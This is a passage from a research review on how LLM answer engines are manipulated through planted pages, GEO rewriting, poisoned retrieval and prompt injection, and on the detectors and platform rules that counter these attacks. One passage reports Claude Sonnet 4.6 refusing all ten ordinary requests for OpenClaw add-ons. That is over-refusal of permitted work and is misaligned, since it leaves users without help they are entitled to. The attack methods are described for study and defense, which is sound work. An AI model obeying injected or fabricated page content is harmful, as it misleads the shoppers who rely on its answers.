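ChatGPT's result overstates its resistance to manipulation. ChatGPT didn't search in 75.8% of its runs, and the researchers counted those attacks as blocked. In about 31% of those runs, it refused on safety grounds, since many of the queries concerned illegal goods. In the other 69%, it misread the query as a statement that needed no search, which wouldn't protect someone who asked a clear question.

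The 98.2% retrieval figure lacks a baseline. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as blocked whenever the engine failed to retrieve the spam page, but answer engines also miss many honest pages that rank on Google. Martinez cites Jaccard similarities of only 0.11 to 0.18 between the pages in Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini. Running the same test on honest pages with similar Google rankings would show how much of the figure is specific to spam.

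When Chen and colleagues sent the engines' rewritten queries back to Google, about 98% failed to bring up the original spam page. Even very small changes in wording cut the success rate below 10%. Ordinary Google results change much less when someone rewords a query slightly, which suggests that this spam depended heavily on exact wording. The test also used models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5.

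In a second experiment, the researchers designed seven techniques for manipulating engines that use language models. One targeted query rewriting, four targeted retrieval and reranking, and two targeted answer writing. The researchers published 450 test pages on their own site: 50 for each new technique, 50 for an old spam technique and 50 plain pages. They then asked the engines to recommend products from that site only. ChatGPT and Gemini did not open the pages, which left seven engines.

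The new techniques did better than the old one. The test pages were in nine groups of equal size, so chance alone would give each group about 11% of the test pages an engine retrieved. Pages using the old technique made up at most 3.5% on any engine. The two most successful techniques were writing pages to match the engine's rewritten queries and dividing pages into shorter passages. On Perplexity, pages with shorter passages made up 28% of the retrieved test pages, and plain pages made up 7%.

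These percentages are shares of the pages that appeared, so they can't be compared with the 0.22% of spam attacks that succeeded on the open web. The engines could choose only among test pages, so the experiment doesn't show whether any would have outranked a real site. Shorter passages would also pass all four of Martinez's tests of honest optimization, so the experiment partly measured which formatting the engines favor. The researchers labelled the pages as tests, took them offline afterwards and reported the weaknesses to the engines' developers.

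### Whether a model endorses what it reads

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after false pages reach the model. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and chose a product or service to promote for each. They saved Google's ten real results for each question and replaced one or three of them with false pages, without putting anything false on the live web.

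Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with the original results and once with each of six kinds of manipulation. The first search always returned the false pages. An attack counted as successful if another language model judged that the answer recommended the promoted product or service.

The success rate was 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three companies have since released newer models. The kind of manipulation mattered as much as the model:

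| Type of manipulation | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden from human readers | 0.3% |
| False facts hidden in the same way | 2.4% |
| False claim in the search snippet only | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Three sources, some citing the others | 37.2% |

This matches the finding by Caville and colleagues that recent models resist commands better than they resist claims. Nearly all 13 models would have looked safe in a test that used only hidden instructions.

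The experiment had a baseline but no placebo. Adding three false pages also removed three real ones, so the model might have recommended the product because it had less information about the alternatives. A further test on Gemini 3 Flash makes that unlikely. The success rate rose from 39% with one seemingly independent source to 55% with two and 77% with three, but stayed about the same when the researchers added copies of a single page, even though the copies also took up space in the results. The position of the false pages had no detectable effect in this test, but Yin and colleagues did find an effect, so an evaluator can't assume that order doesn't matter for an untested model.

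Counting only successes also misses partial influence. The judge scored how far each answer moved toward the attacker's goal, from 0 to 1. Among failed attacks that used sources citing one another, 15.0% of answers scored at least 0.3 higher than the answer to the same question with the original results. For the three attack types that almost never worked, only about 2.6% did. Those three types serve as a rough placebo, so ordinary variation probably explains only a small part of the 15.0%.

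None of the 264 attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. It could be as high as nearly 7% if the six attacks on each question are counted as one observation because they share a question and a target.

A model can also get a low manipulation rate by rejecting too much. Detecting this requires tests with unmanipulated search results. In a side test, the researchers asked for add-ons to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. With the original search results, Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of ten requests, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons outright. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. When false pages promoted an invented add-on, Sonnet never recommended it and GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time. The problem may be narrow, since Sonnet did not reject legitimate software in 11 requests about other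 tools with unmanipulated search results.

A model may also resist false pages because it relies on what it learned in training. Chen and colleagues suspect that the GPT models, which searched little, did this. *DeepStress* (2026), a test of search agents given unreliable evidence, warns that a correct answer may only mean that the test question was in the training data. Asking about products released after the model's training would help separate good judgment from memory.

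The choice of judge matters too. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, but it also wrote the false pages and was one of the models tested. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 check a sample of the judgments, and the two judges agreed completely. They also found that models rated their own answers too highly. In successful attacks involving consumer technology, models gave their answers an average credibility score of 0.61, compared with 0.30 from the outside judge. Martinez recommends using a judge that comes from a different model family and doesn't know which answers come from attacked runs, and having people check a sample of its judgments.

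### Why success rates from different papers can't be ranked

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each study measures it accurately. They draw an analogy to medical trials, where it would be a mistake to judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with an old treatment's three-year rate.

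Two of the studies above tested successive Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, but their methods differed too much to show which model is harder to manipulate. Chen, Ren and colleagues gave the attacker one attempt per case, and Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the promoted target. Caville and colleagues allowed up to twenty attempts and counted the best. On the two questions for which they tried every technique, Sonnet 5 put the promoted business first in 12 of 46 trials (26%), but its rate after one attempt was also zero. The studies also used different questions, pages and definitions of success.

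The table shows how much the definitions vary.

| Study | What counts as success | Runs counted | What the test guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Hong and colleagues, spam test | Spam page among the final references | All | Page ranked on Google |
| Chen, Ren and colleagues | Answer recommends the target | All attacked runs | False pages in the first search results |
| Yin and colleagues, full system | Product among three recommendations | All altered listings | Listing is in the index |
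| Caville and colleagues | Business ranks first in any of up to 20 attempts | All trials | Edited page in the context |
| Bi and colleagues | Answer presents the invented brand favorably | Runs in which the agent saw the brand | Nothing beyond that exposure |

*Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a common standard to make such results comparable. Four of the researchers work at Google or Google DeepMind. The standard would describe each edit by the part of the page it changes, the operation it performs and the cue it is meant to strengthen. For example, moving a paragraph of evidence to the top changes the page's structure by reordering it, to make the evidence more prominent. Each benchmark would list the edits it allows, so that a method doesn't look better just because it can rewrite a whole page while another can only add a sentence.

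An evaluator could compare engines by giving them all the same original and edited pages, or by running the same attacker separately against each one with the same number of attempts. The first method is easier to reproduce, but it can understate an engine's susceptibility if the edits were developed against a different engine. For example, a test that used only the edits developed against Haiku 4.5 would have made Sonnet 5 look less susceptible than it was.

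Under the standard, evaluators would also report the quality of the engine's answers before and after the edits, and the share of edits that obeyed the rules. They would decide in advance how to score failed attempts, and an engine could not earn a good score by refusing to recommend anything.

*Humanity's Last Choice* is a proposal without experiments, so nobody yet knows whether different groups would label the same edit the same way. It requires evaluators to say how pages reach the model, but not to test retrieval, so two compliant benchmarks could give different estimates of how dangerous an attack is. The three labels also don't record whether a claim is true. Adding a genuine laboratory report to ErgoChair's page could get the same labels as adding a forged one, so a test for manipulation would need to check the evidence separately.

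## Detecting and discounting manipulated sources

An operator that finds its engine easy to manipulate can remove suspicious pages, rank them lower, or let the model read them but give them less weight. Each of these defenses can also hurt honest sites. If a filter mistakes ErgoChair's genuine laboratory report for a forged one, the retailer loses its place in the answer and shoppers lose good evidence. To judge a defense, we need to know what share of attacks it stops and what share of honest pages it harms.

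Most published tests come from research on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. These tests typically ask factual questions with one correct answer, and the attacker plants documents that support a wrong one. Choosing an office chair is less clear-cut because several answers can be reasonable.

### Keeping spam out of the index

Search engines were filtering spam long before they used language models to write answers. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers in 2005 classified spam by whether it manipulated a page's text, links or behavior, and how others in 2006 detected it from statistical signs such as an unusually high density of keywords. An answer engine that draws on a conventional index benefits from much of this protection. In the tests by Chen, Hong and colleagues, retrieval stopped about 98%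 of old-style spam.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer proposals for cleaning a collection before the engine searches it. RAGRank adds a source's authority to its retrieval score, SeCon-RAG filters documents by their meaning and by how they cluster together, and a third method removes hidden prompts from a page's code. The survey doesn't compare the methods' success rates.

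Authority scores favor established sites, so they make it harder for an honest new shop to appear. They also do little against a false post on a platform with a high score. Removing hidden text can stop instructions that shoppers can't see, but it leaves false claims in the visible text.

### Why text perplexity misses fluent persuasion

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. The model estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

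perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If every word in a text has a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20, whereas a garbled string with word probabilities of 1 in 5,000 has a perplexity of 5,000. Averaging over a whole page can hide the garbled string, since adding 10 garbled words to 190 ordinary ones raises the page's perplexity only from 20 to about 26. Some filters therefore score short stretches of text separately.

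Fluent persuasion gets through because its words are predictable. A language model writing a fake review mostly chooses words that language models expect. The score also doesn't measure whether a claim is true. "The seat holds 150 kg" and "The seat holds 180 kg" are about equally predictable, whichever is correct.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on product listings and web passages in *SCI-Defense*. Their perplexity filter caught only 2.8% of attacks that imitated step-by-step reasoning and 5.4% of those that imitated customer reviews, while wrongly flagging 1.3% of honest texts. It caught 22% of 1,776 less natural texts from StealthRank, the gradient attack. The researchers had set the filter's threshold on different listings, and one less than half as high would have suited the StealthRank texts better. An operator therefore has to calibrate even this simple filter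 on its own pages.

### Looking for persuasion instead

Yu and colleagues designed SCI-Defense to stop manipulation from succeeding, leave honest listings alone, and tie every intervention to a specific listing and reason so that the seller can appeal. The last goal rules out defenses that rewrite every page.

A language model reads each listing and scores it from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices:

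- appeals to authority, such as piled-up endorsements
- social proof, such as claims that everyone is buying the product
- artificial urgency
- comparisons that disparage competitors
- a story that leads the reader step by step to a verdict

The system then combines the scores so that, in practice, it flags a listing when any single device reaches about 0.8. Two smaller checks look for unnatural strings and inflated relevance. Flagged listings move to the bottom of the ranking, and the platform records what triggered the flag.

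Yu and colleagues tested the system on 1,152 attacks produced with CORE, the query-based method of Jin and colleagues. The system caught 89.6% of the reasoning attacks and 96.2% of the review attacks, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed a listing into the top three.

On a subset of 240 attacks, 105 of which succeeded without a defense, they compared SCI-Defense with two methods that change every listing:

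| Defense | Successful attacks blocked | Honest listings altered or demoted | Honest listings pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase every listing | 98 of 105 | 100% | 4.0% |
| Cut every description to 500 characters | 104 of 105 | 100% | 4.5% |
| SCI-Defense | 104 of 105 | 1.6% | 0.6% |

The main advantage of SCI-Defense is thus that it spares honest sellers. Its detection rates look less impressive beside those of a filter that checked only length, which caught 80–87% of attacks with a similar rate of false alarms. That filter worked because the attacked listings were long, with a median of 4,444 characters compared with 1,240 for honest ones. When the researchers shortened the attacks to the length of honest listings, the filter became useless, while the persuasion scores still tended to be higher for attacks. But most of the shortened attacks that worked stayed below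 SCI-Defense's threshold. The shortened attacks succeeded 17.5–19% of the time without a defense and 15–19% with SCI-Defense. Shortening had already weakened them, since the full-length versions succeeded 51% of the time.

The system also did much worse outside shopping. On web passages it caught only 50% of reasoning attacks and 77% of review attacks, compared with 98% and 100% on Amazon listings. Arguments for an informational page contain less sales talk, so the judge has less to detect.

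More fundamentally, the judge doesn't check whether claims are true. It flagged 70% of listings with invented expert quotations but only 2.7% of those with added statistics. An honest seller with many genuine certifications can also look suspicious. Dropping the authority score would have reduced false alarms from 1.2% to 0.5% without missing any more of the CORE attacks. Yu and colleagues kept the score because it targets fake endorsements, and the system caught all 120 of those in a separate test.

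The same model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the listings and judged them, which may have made the attacks easier to recognize. A stronger OpenAI model made nearly the same decisions on a sample. TopCited.ai, one of the researchers' affiliations, already uses SCI-Defense, so an evaluation by an outside group would be valuable.

### How many flagged pages are really manipulated

Suppose 20 of 1,000 pages are manipulated, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the honest pages. It would flag 18 manipulated pages and about 29 honest ones, so only about 38% of the flagged pages would be manipulated. An operator that deleted every flagged page would delete more honest pages than manipulated ones.

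A laboratory test can hide this problem. If half the test pages were manipulated, 97% of the same filter's flags would be correct, compared with about 6% if only 0.2% of the pages were manipulated. Manipulation is also much more common for some questions than others. Tang and colleagues found that, on questions a paid network was targeting, the network's accounts had written 18% of the pages Wenxin cited. At that rate, about 87% of the filter's flags would be correct.

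SCI-Defense does better than the hypothetical filter because it raises fewer false alarms. If 2% of listings were manipulated and SCI-Defense caught about 93% of them, its average detection rate, roughly 61% of its flags would be correct and the other 39% would fall on honest sellers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a large catalog would produce many false flags. It is therefore useful for each flag to come with a reason that can be reviewed, and better to use a flag to trigger a second check before removing a page.

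### Comparing sources with one another

A page that looks convincing on its own may look odd beside the other retrieved pages. GRADA uses this idea to rerank retrieved documents. It links each pair of documents by their similarity and passes scores along the links, much as Google's original PageRank algorithm passed importance along links between web pages. A document scores higher when it resembles other high-scoring documents.

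Attackers often make a document resemble the user's question so that the retriever will find it. The strongest version of GRADA therefore subtracts a penalty for that resemblance:

link strength = similarity of the two documents − α × (sum of their similarities to the question)

The strength of a link can't fall below zero, and α sets the size of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.3. Two honest chair reviews have a similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.5 each to the question, so their link is 0.6 − 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.3. A planted page has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.4 to one of the reviews. Its link to that review is 0.4 − 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.5) = −0.02, which is raised to zero, so the planted page gets no support from the review.

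Zheng and colleagues planted one false document per question, retrieved ten documents, and passed the best five to the model. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the attacker's answer under PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants documents supporting a chosen false answer. Natural Questions, like MS MARCO, is a standard collection of questions.

| Defense | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
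| None | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| GRADA, comparing meaning | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| GRADA, comparing words | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| GRADA, comparing words, with the penalty | 3% | 8.5% |

Even the version that compares meaning reduced the attack success rate of documents with injected instructions from 98% to 2% on Natural Questions and from 88% to 3% on MS MARCO. Two ordinary rerankers made little difference, because they rank by relevance and the planted documents appeared relevant. Rerankers had also weakened Qian's attack on retrievers without stopping it.

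GRADA's two simpler versions did much worse on HotpotQA, where answering a question means combining facts from several documents. They reduced PoisonedRAG's success there by only about 10%. Genuine documents about different parts of a question may have little in common, so similarity is a poor guide to which ones to keep. A page with important information that no other source has could be dropped for the same reason.

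RobustRAG compares answers instead of documents. The model answers the question from each page separately, and the system builds a final answer from the keywords in those answers, so one false page can affect only one of them. But the model may not be able to answer questions that require combining information from several pages, and Zheng and colleagues found that RobustRAG's accuracy was up to 21 percentage points lower than GRADA's.

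Both methods assume that most retrieved pages are honest. Several planted pages can support one another, and Chen, Ren and colleagues found that seemingly independent sources became more persuasive as their number grew.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a detector that treats agreement between pages as a warning sign. It uses the operator's access to gradients to find the words on each page that most influence the model, and raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across pages. With five planted documents per question, its balanced setting caught about 88% of attacks on average across three models, but also raised an alarm for 13.2% of questions with only honest sources. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 7.7%.

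Honest sources also agree with each other. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the correct answer, and it raised a false alarm in 39% of cases. GRADA would have tended to reward the same agreement. The text alone may not show whether to penalize or reward agreement, because five magazines that tested ErgoChair's chair can agree as closely as five posts from a paid network. An operator needs other evidence, such as the coordinated posting times and copied titles that Tang and colleagues used to link accounts.

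### Separating instructions from documents

Prompt injection leaves a more specific trace than a false claim, because it is meant to change what the model does. TaskTracker, which Tran and colleagues review, uses changes in the model's activations to detect when an instruction has diverted the model from its task. PIShield also checks the model's internal state for injected instructions. An operator without access to activations can have another language model screen each page.

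*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) included a screening model in its tests on three open models and three sets of questions. With this screen, documents containing injected instructions succeeded 25–40% of the time, while PoisonedRAG's false statements succeeded 58–64% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the injection attack planted one document per question and PoisonedRAG planted ten. But it fits the earlier evidence that injected instructions are easier to resist than false claims.

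Screening sources for instructions can wrongly flag legitimate pages. An assembly guide for an office chair is full of commands, and an article about prompt injection may quote an attack. A useful screen has to distinguish instructions meant for the reader from instructions meant for the model.

### Judging reliability while writing the answer

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) present GEO Defender, which combines a small reranker with advice for the model that writes the answer. They trained the reranker to place both the original page and another relevant page above a rewritten copy of the original.

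The advice comes from a library that a language model writes by comparing past cases in which the engine resisted a rewritten page with cases in which the page influenced the answer or the engine ignored good evidence. Its entries describe warning signs, harmless pages that look suspicious, and borderline cases. The answering model reads the library along with the retrieved pages, so the operator can use a closed model and doesn't have to retrain it.

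Each test started with ten candidate pages, one of them rewritten with one of seven GEO methods, and the model received the best five. The researchers built the defense from 36 examples covering three of the methods, then tested it on 616 examples covering all seven. The table gives averages for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column shows how much the answers used the other pages, compared with answers written when no page had been altered.

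| Defense | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of the other pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning about manipulated sources | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

A general warning in the prompt was a poor substitute for specific experience. The warning worked best on GPT-5.5, but with it that model also used the other pages much less (71.7%, compared with 89.7% without a defense).

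On GPT-5.5, the reranker alone reduced use of the rewritten page from 45.5% to 10.1%, and the library alone reduced it to 10.4%. But use of the other pages fell to 78.0% with the library alone and rose to 98.8% with the reranker alone. Using both reduced use of the rewritten page the most, to 5.0%, with use of the other pages at 86.7%. An operator worried about harming honest sources might reasonably choose the reranker alone.

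The study's definition of an attack is a more serious problem. Li and colleagues say the rewritten pages remain factually faithful to the originals and needn't contain false statements or hidden instructions. They define an attack by its malicious purpose, which a reranker can't detect. If ErgoChair truthfully rewrote its product page to put the seat dimensions first, the defense might demote it, and the demotion would be counted as a success. The last column of the table wouldn't show this harm, because it counts only pages that nobody had rewritten. The 50.3% may also include answers that would have cited the original page anyway.

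Yu and colleagues instead treated four kinds of purely stylistic rewriting as legitimate, and SCI-Defense flagged only 1.7% of those rewrites. GEO Defender's much larger effect on rewritten pages is therefore not clear evidence that it stops manipulation better.

### Whether reading the model's internals helps defenders

An operator can see how strongly its model attends to each page while writing an answer. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, argue that one false page must have an unusually large influence on the answer to override nine accurate ones. Their filter adds up the attention from the answer to the most-attended words on each page. If a few pages receive far more than the rest, the filter removes the page with the most attention and checks again.

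Given an honest and a manipulated set of pages for the same question, the researchers' method identified the manipulated set 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The filter reduced attack success to averages of 5–7%, depending on the questions, from as much as 88% without a defense. It also lowered accuracy by 4–6% on average when there was no attack.

The attention filter does not need access to the model that writes the answer. For GPT-4o, whose internals are closed, Choudhary and colleagues measured attention in the open model Mistral-7B instead. On average across their published results for two attacks on three sets of questions, one version of the filter reduced the attacks' success rate from 24% to 7%. It also lowered accuracy without an attack by 5–7 percentage points. But RobustRAG's keyword method, which doesn't use internals, reduced the success rate to 3%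 and lowered accuracy by only 1–6 points. The attention filter had the advantage when Mistral-7B wrote the answers itself, lowering accuracy by 4–8 points, compared with 11–23 for the keyword method.

The researchers also designed attacks to evade the filter, using full access to the model and the honest pages. These succeeded up to 35% of the time but took up to three hours of computing per question. The filter can also remove honest pages. If only ErgoChair's page gives the height of its seat, a good answer about the height should rely heavily on that page, so the filter may remove it. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this limit and assume that at least two honest passages support the correct answer.

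Other detectors learn to recognize manipulation from examples. *RevPRAG* (2024) trains a detector on the model's activations and reports catching 97–99.9% of manipulated answers. The detector wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of correct answers in most settings, and 6–7% in two.

The detector did much worse when another group tested it. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, with two of the five retrieved documents planted. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a random manipulated case higher than a random clean one; guessing gives 0.5.

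| Detector | What it uses | AUC on three sets of questions |
|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | Attention | 0.83–0.93 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | Attention | 0.80–0.88 |
| RevPRAG | Activations | 0.71–0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked directly | Text | 0.79–0.85 |

D-SCAN is the group's own method, which gives them a reason to prefer it. The two studies of RevPRAG also measured detection on different sets of attacks. The original counted only successful attacks, while the retest also included attacks that failed to change the answer. The number of planted documents probably doesn't explain the gap, since the original study reports detection rates of at least 97% when two of the five documents were planted.

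In the last row, asking a small open model whether the documents looked manipulated worked almost as well as one-answer D-SCAN. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that internals give defenders a large advantage. But it varies by model, and two larger Qwen models scored only 0.54–0.73.

Ren and colleagues also found that manipulated answers had higher confidence than clean ones and varied less between runs. An operator that used confidence to decide which answers to trust could therefore end up trusting manipulated ones.

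All these learned detectors need examples of attacks. Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, tried to do without them. Llama-3.1-8B summarized up to ten sets of honest documents for each question, and Levi measured the activations, the meaning of the output and the model's uncertainty about its words. A statistical test then checked whether a summary was an outlier when its source documents included a planted one. Testing summaries was as effective as testing answers to the attacker's target question, so the defender didn't need to know that question.

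The method missed 486 of 2,496 manipulated sets, or 19.5%. Every set it caught was detectable from the uncertainty score, which needs the probabilities of the output words but not the activations, so the activations detected nothing extra. Levi did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell how many flags would be correct in practice. The method also needs documents already known to be honest, which an operator may not have for an obscure question.

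These results suggest that access to internals can help a defender, but not that it reliably beats a good text-based method. The tests also used attacks that push one false answer. A page may be able to move ErgoChair from third to first in a list of real chairs without dominating the model's attention.

### Attacks the defenses were not tuned for

A defense can work well against the attacks its designers anticipated and fail against a new one. Jung and colleagues tested seven defenses against PoisonedRAG, a familiar attack, and CamoDocs, their new one. Each attack planted ten false documents per question. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4-mini on HotpotQA.

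| Defense | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that nearly repeat the question | 9% | 76% |
| Answer from parts of the evidence and vote | 60% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | 52% | 61% |
| Remove statistical outliers | 62% | 76% |
| Screen documents with a language model | 63% | 70% |
| Rerank the documents | 61% | 57% |
| TrustRAG | 6% | 24% |

The first defense looked excellent against the attack it suited but was nearly worthless against the other. Testing only against PoisonedRAG would not have revealed this weakness. RobustRAG did badly against both attacks because ten planted documents could outnumber the genuine ones. A single seller could outnumber genuine documents more easily in a data void than for a search like "best office chair".

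The new attack, CamoDocs, did best on HotpotQA. On MS MARCO, with three open models, it succeeded only about 25% of the time on average across the defenses, compared with 43–45% for PoisonedRAG. New attacks aren't always stronger, and these results don't show how GRADA, SCI-Defense or GEO Defender would have done.

Of the defenses tested, TrustRAG worked best against CamoDocs. It removes documents that form suspiciously tight clusters or conflict with what the model learned in training. Jung and colleagues measured how it affects accuracy when there is no attack, using Llama-3.1-8B on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that the model can't answer from its training alone. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. Without any documents, the model scored 3%.

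On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed only 13% of the documents when there was no attack, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The model already knew many of those answers, so losing evidence mattered less. But an answer engine often searches because the model doesn't know the answer. If a shopper asks about a chair released last week, a defense that discards most of the evidence may remove the real reviews along with a false one.

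## Platform rules, disclosure and incentives

Detection and filtering act on pages that sellers have already published. Platform rules and consumer law can discourage sellers from publishing manipulative pages, but only if someone can spot the manipulation and penalize the seller who gains from it.

### What Google and Microsoft prohibit

On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the opening of its spam policy. The old version, quoted in Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems "into ranking content highly".

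Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes the change as a clarification that the spam policies apply to all of Google Search, and PPC Land (2026) notes that it adds no new rules. The existing bans on hidden text, mass-produced pages and bought links now explicitly cover AI Overviews and AI Mode. It wasn't obvious before that they did. In January 2025, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google could show sites in AI Overviews even if they were under a manual action, a penalty Google imposes after human review.

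A site that breaks Google's policy may rank lower or disappear from results. If it keeps trying to get around the rules, Google may remove more of its pages or bar it from some search features. Owners learn of a manual action through Search Console and can ask Google to reconsider (Google, 2024). Recovering from an automated demotion can take months, according to Google's page on spam updates. Since April 2026, Google may also use spam reports from the public as grounds for manual action, so if a rival finds hidden text on ErgoChair's page and reports it, Google may act on the report.

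Outsiders can't easily tell how often Google penalizes manipulation of AI answers. PPC Land notes that Google never disclosed what its March 2026 spam update targeted. Enforcement can also lag well behind a rule. Google announced its policy on site reputation abuse in March 2024 and began enforcing it by hand two months later, but was still developing automated detection in 2025.

Microsoft banned prompt injection earlier, in July 2024, when it told site owners not to put it on their pages and threatened to demote or delist sites that did, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024). Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft rewrote the guidelines in February 2026. They now have a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, and the rule on keyword stuffing also covers text designed to trigger citations. The guidelines also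 name GEO as a way to make content eligible for AI answers, though Microsoft does not promise citations.

Rules for websites don't cover every way to influence an assistant. Demoting a company's pages in Bing wouldn't disable its "Summarize with AI" buttons. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) describes how Microsoft responded to these buttons by adding protections to Copilot.

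### Where optimization becomes spam

Google's policy often depends on a site owner's purpose, so two retailers could publish the same pages and only one would be breaking the rule.

It is less clear whether Google prohibits paid mentions. Its spam policy bans paying for links to improve rankings unless the site marks them as sponsored or tells search engines to ignore them, but it doesn't list paying someone to name a product without a link. Google's guide to AI features, published the same day as the policy change, says only that seeking "inauthentic mentions" is less helpful than it might seem. PPC Land mistakenly attributes that passage to the spam policy and concludes that services selling manufactured mentions now clearly violate it.

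Lily Ray, who leads search optimization at the marketing agency Amsive, asked whether the passage covers paid mentions and agreements between companies to mention each other. The policy's general definition of spam is broad enough to include both, and Google reserves the right to act against practices it hasn't listed. This makes the rules harder to evade, but it leaves ErgoChair unsure whether it may pay a blogger to discuss its chairs.

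Optimizers can reasonably argue that small publishers need some way to be found. Large brands already have reputations and links, and most of the variation in citation counts in Moore and Dunne's data was between sites. In its guidelines, Microsoft itself advises site owners to state facts directly and put essential information near the top. Even following that advice can be hard for a small publisher. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Search Engine Journal that optimizing for answer engines requires extensive collaboration among writers, web developers, public relations staff and advertising teams.

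The reply justifies clear pages and genuine evidence, but not invented reviews, which large brands can buy just as easily. Honest optimization may not help small publishers for long, since Puerto and colleagues found that its benefits shrink as more competitors adopt it.

### Manipulated text on someone else's site

Suppose someone praises ErgoChair in a Reddit thread without disclosing that the retailer paid for the comment. Google can't fairly penalize ErgoChair's site without evidence of who paid for the comment, because a rival might have planted it to get ErgoChair penalized. Penalizing Reddit would hide many honest posts, and removing only that thread would still hide the honest comments in it.

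Google treats spammy forum posts as a policy violation, but acknowledges that site owners often don't know about them. A separate rule covers outside content placed on a respected site mainly to exploit that site's ranking, but exempts forums and comment sections. Moderators are better placed to remove the comment, although they may not know about the payment either.

Google also has reasons to keep forums prominent. Ray told Fortune (2024) that Google had ranked user-generated content higher so that people could find answers from others like them, and that spammers had taken advantage. An engine that ignored forums would be harder to manipulate in this way, but it would lose much of what real owners say about their chairs.

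Google's treatment of paid articles also depends on the user's location. In August 2026, Google changed how it enforces the rule on respected sites in the European Economic Area, where the European Commission had been investigating the rule since November 2025. Elsewhere, Google can penalize a publisher with a manual action if its paid chair review breaks the rule. For users in the area, Google may instead rank that part of the site separately, without the penalty. The same article could therefore be more likely to reach an answer in France than in the United States.

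### A game between two sellers

Even sellers who would prefer an honest market can have a reason to manipulate. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models this as a game between two identical sellers. The dollar amounts below are invented, but the payoffs follow Hu's formulas.

Suppose shoppers who ask an answer engine about office chairs bring in $100 of profit a month. ErgoChair and a rival split this equally if both are honest. An attack costs $5 a month and succeeds half the time. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the answers become so poor that the market shrinks to $20, leaving $10 each.

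If ErgoChair attacks alone, it is equally likely to earn $100 or $50. That averages $75, or $70 after the $5 cost of the attack. The rival averages $25. If both attack, ErgoChair is equally likely to earn $100, $50, $10 or $0, which averages $40, or $35 after the cost. Each cell gives ErgoChair's profit first.

| | Rival stays honest | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| ErgoChair stays honest | $50, $50 | $25, $70 |
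| ErgoChair manipulates | $70, $25 | $35, $35 |

Nestaas and colleagues found this prisoner's dilemma on Bing and Perplexity. Each seller earns more by manipulating, whatever the other does, so both manipulate and earn $35 each instead of the $50 they would earn if neither did.

### When repeated competition keeps sellers honest

The result can change if the sellers meet every month. In Hu's main analysis, both start honest, and if either attacks, both attack in every later month. ErgoChair must then weigh one month at $70 followed by $35 a month against $50 a month indefinitely. Hu shows that honesty pays if the value a seller places today on a dollar of next month's profit is at least

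(profit from attacking alone − profit when both are honest) ÷ (profit from attacking alone − profit when both attack)

Here that is (70 − 50) ÷ (70 − 35) ≈ 0.57, or 57 cents.

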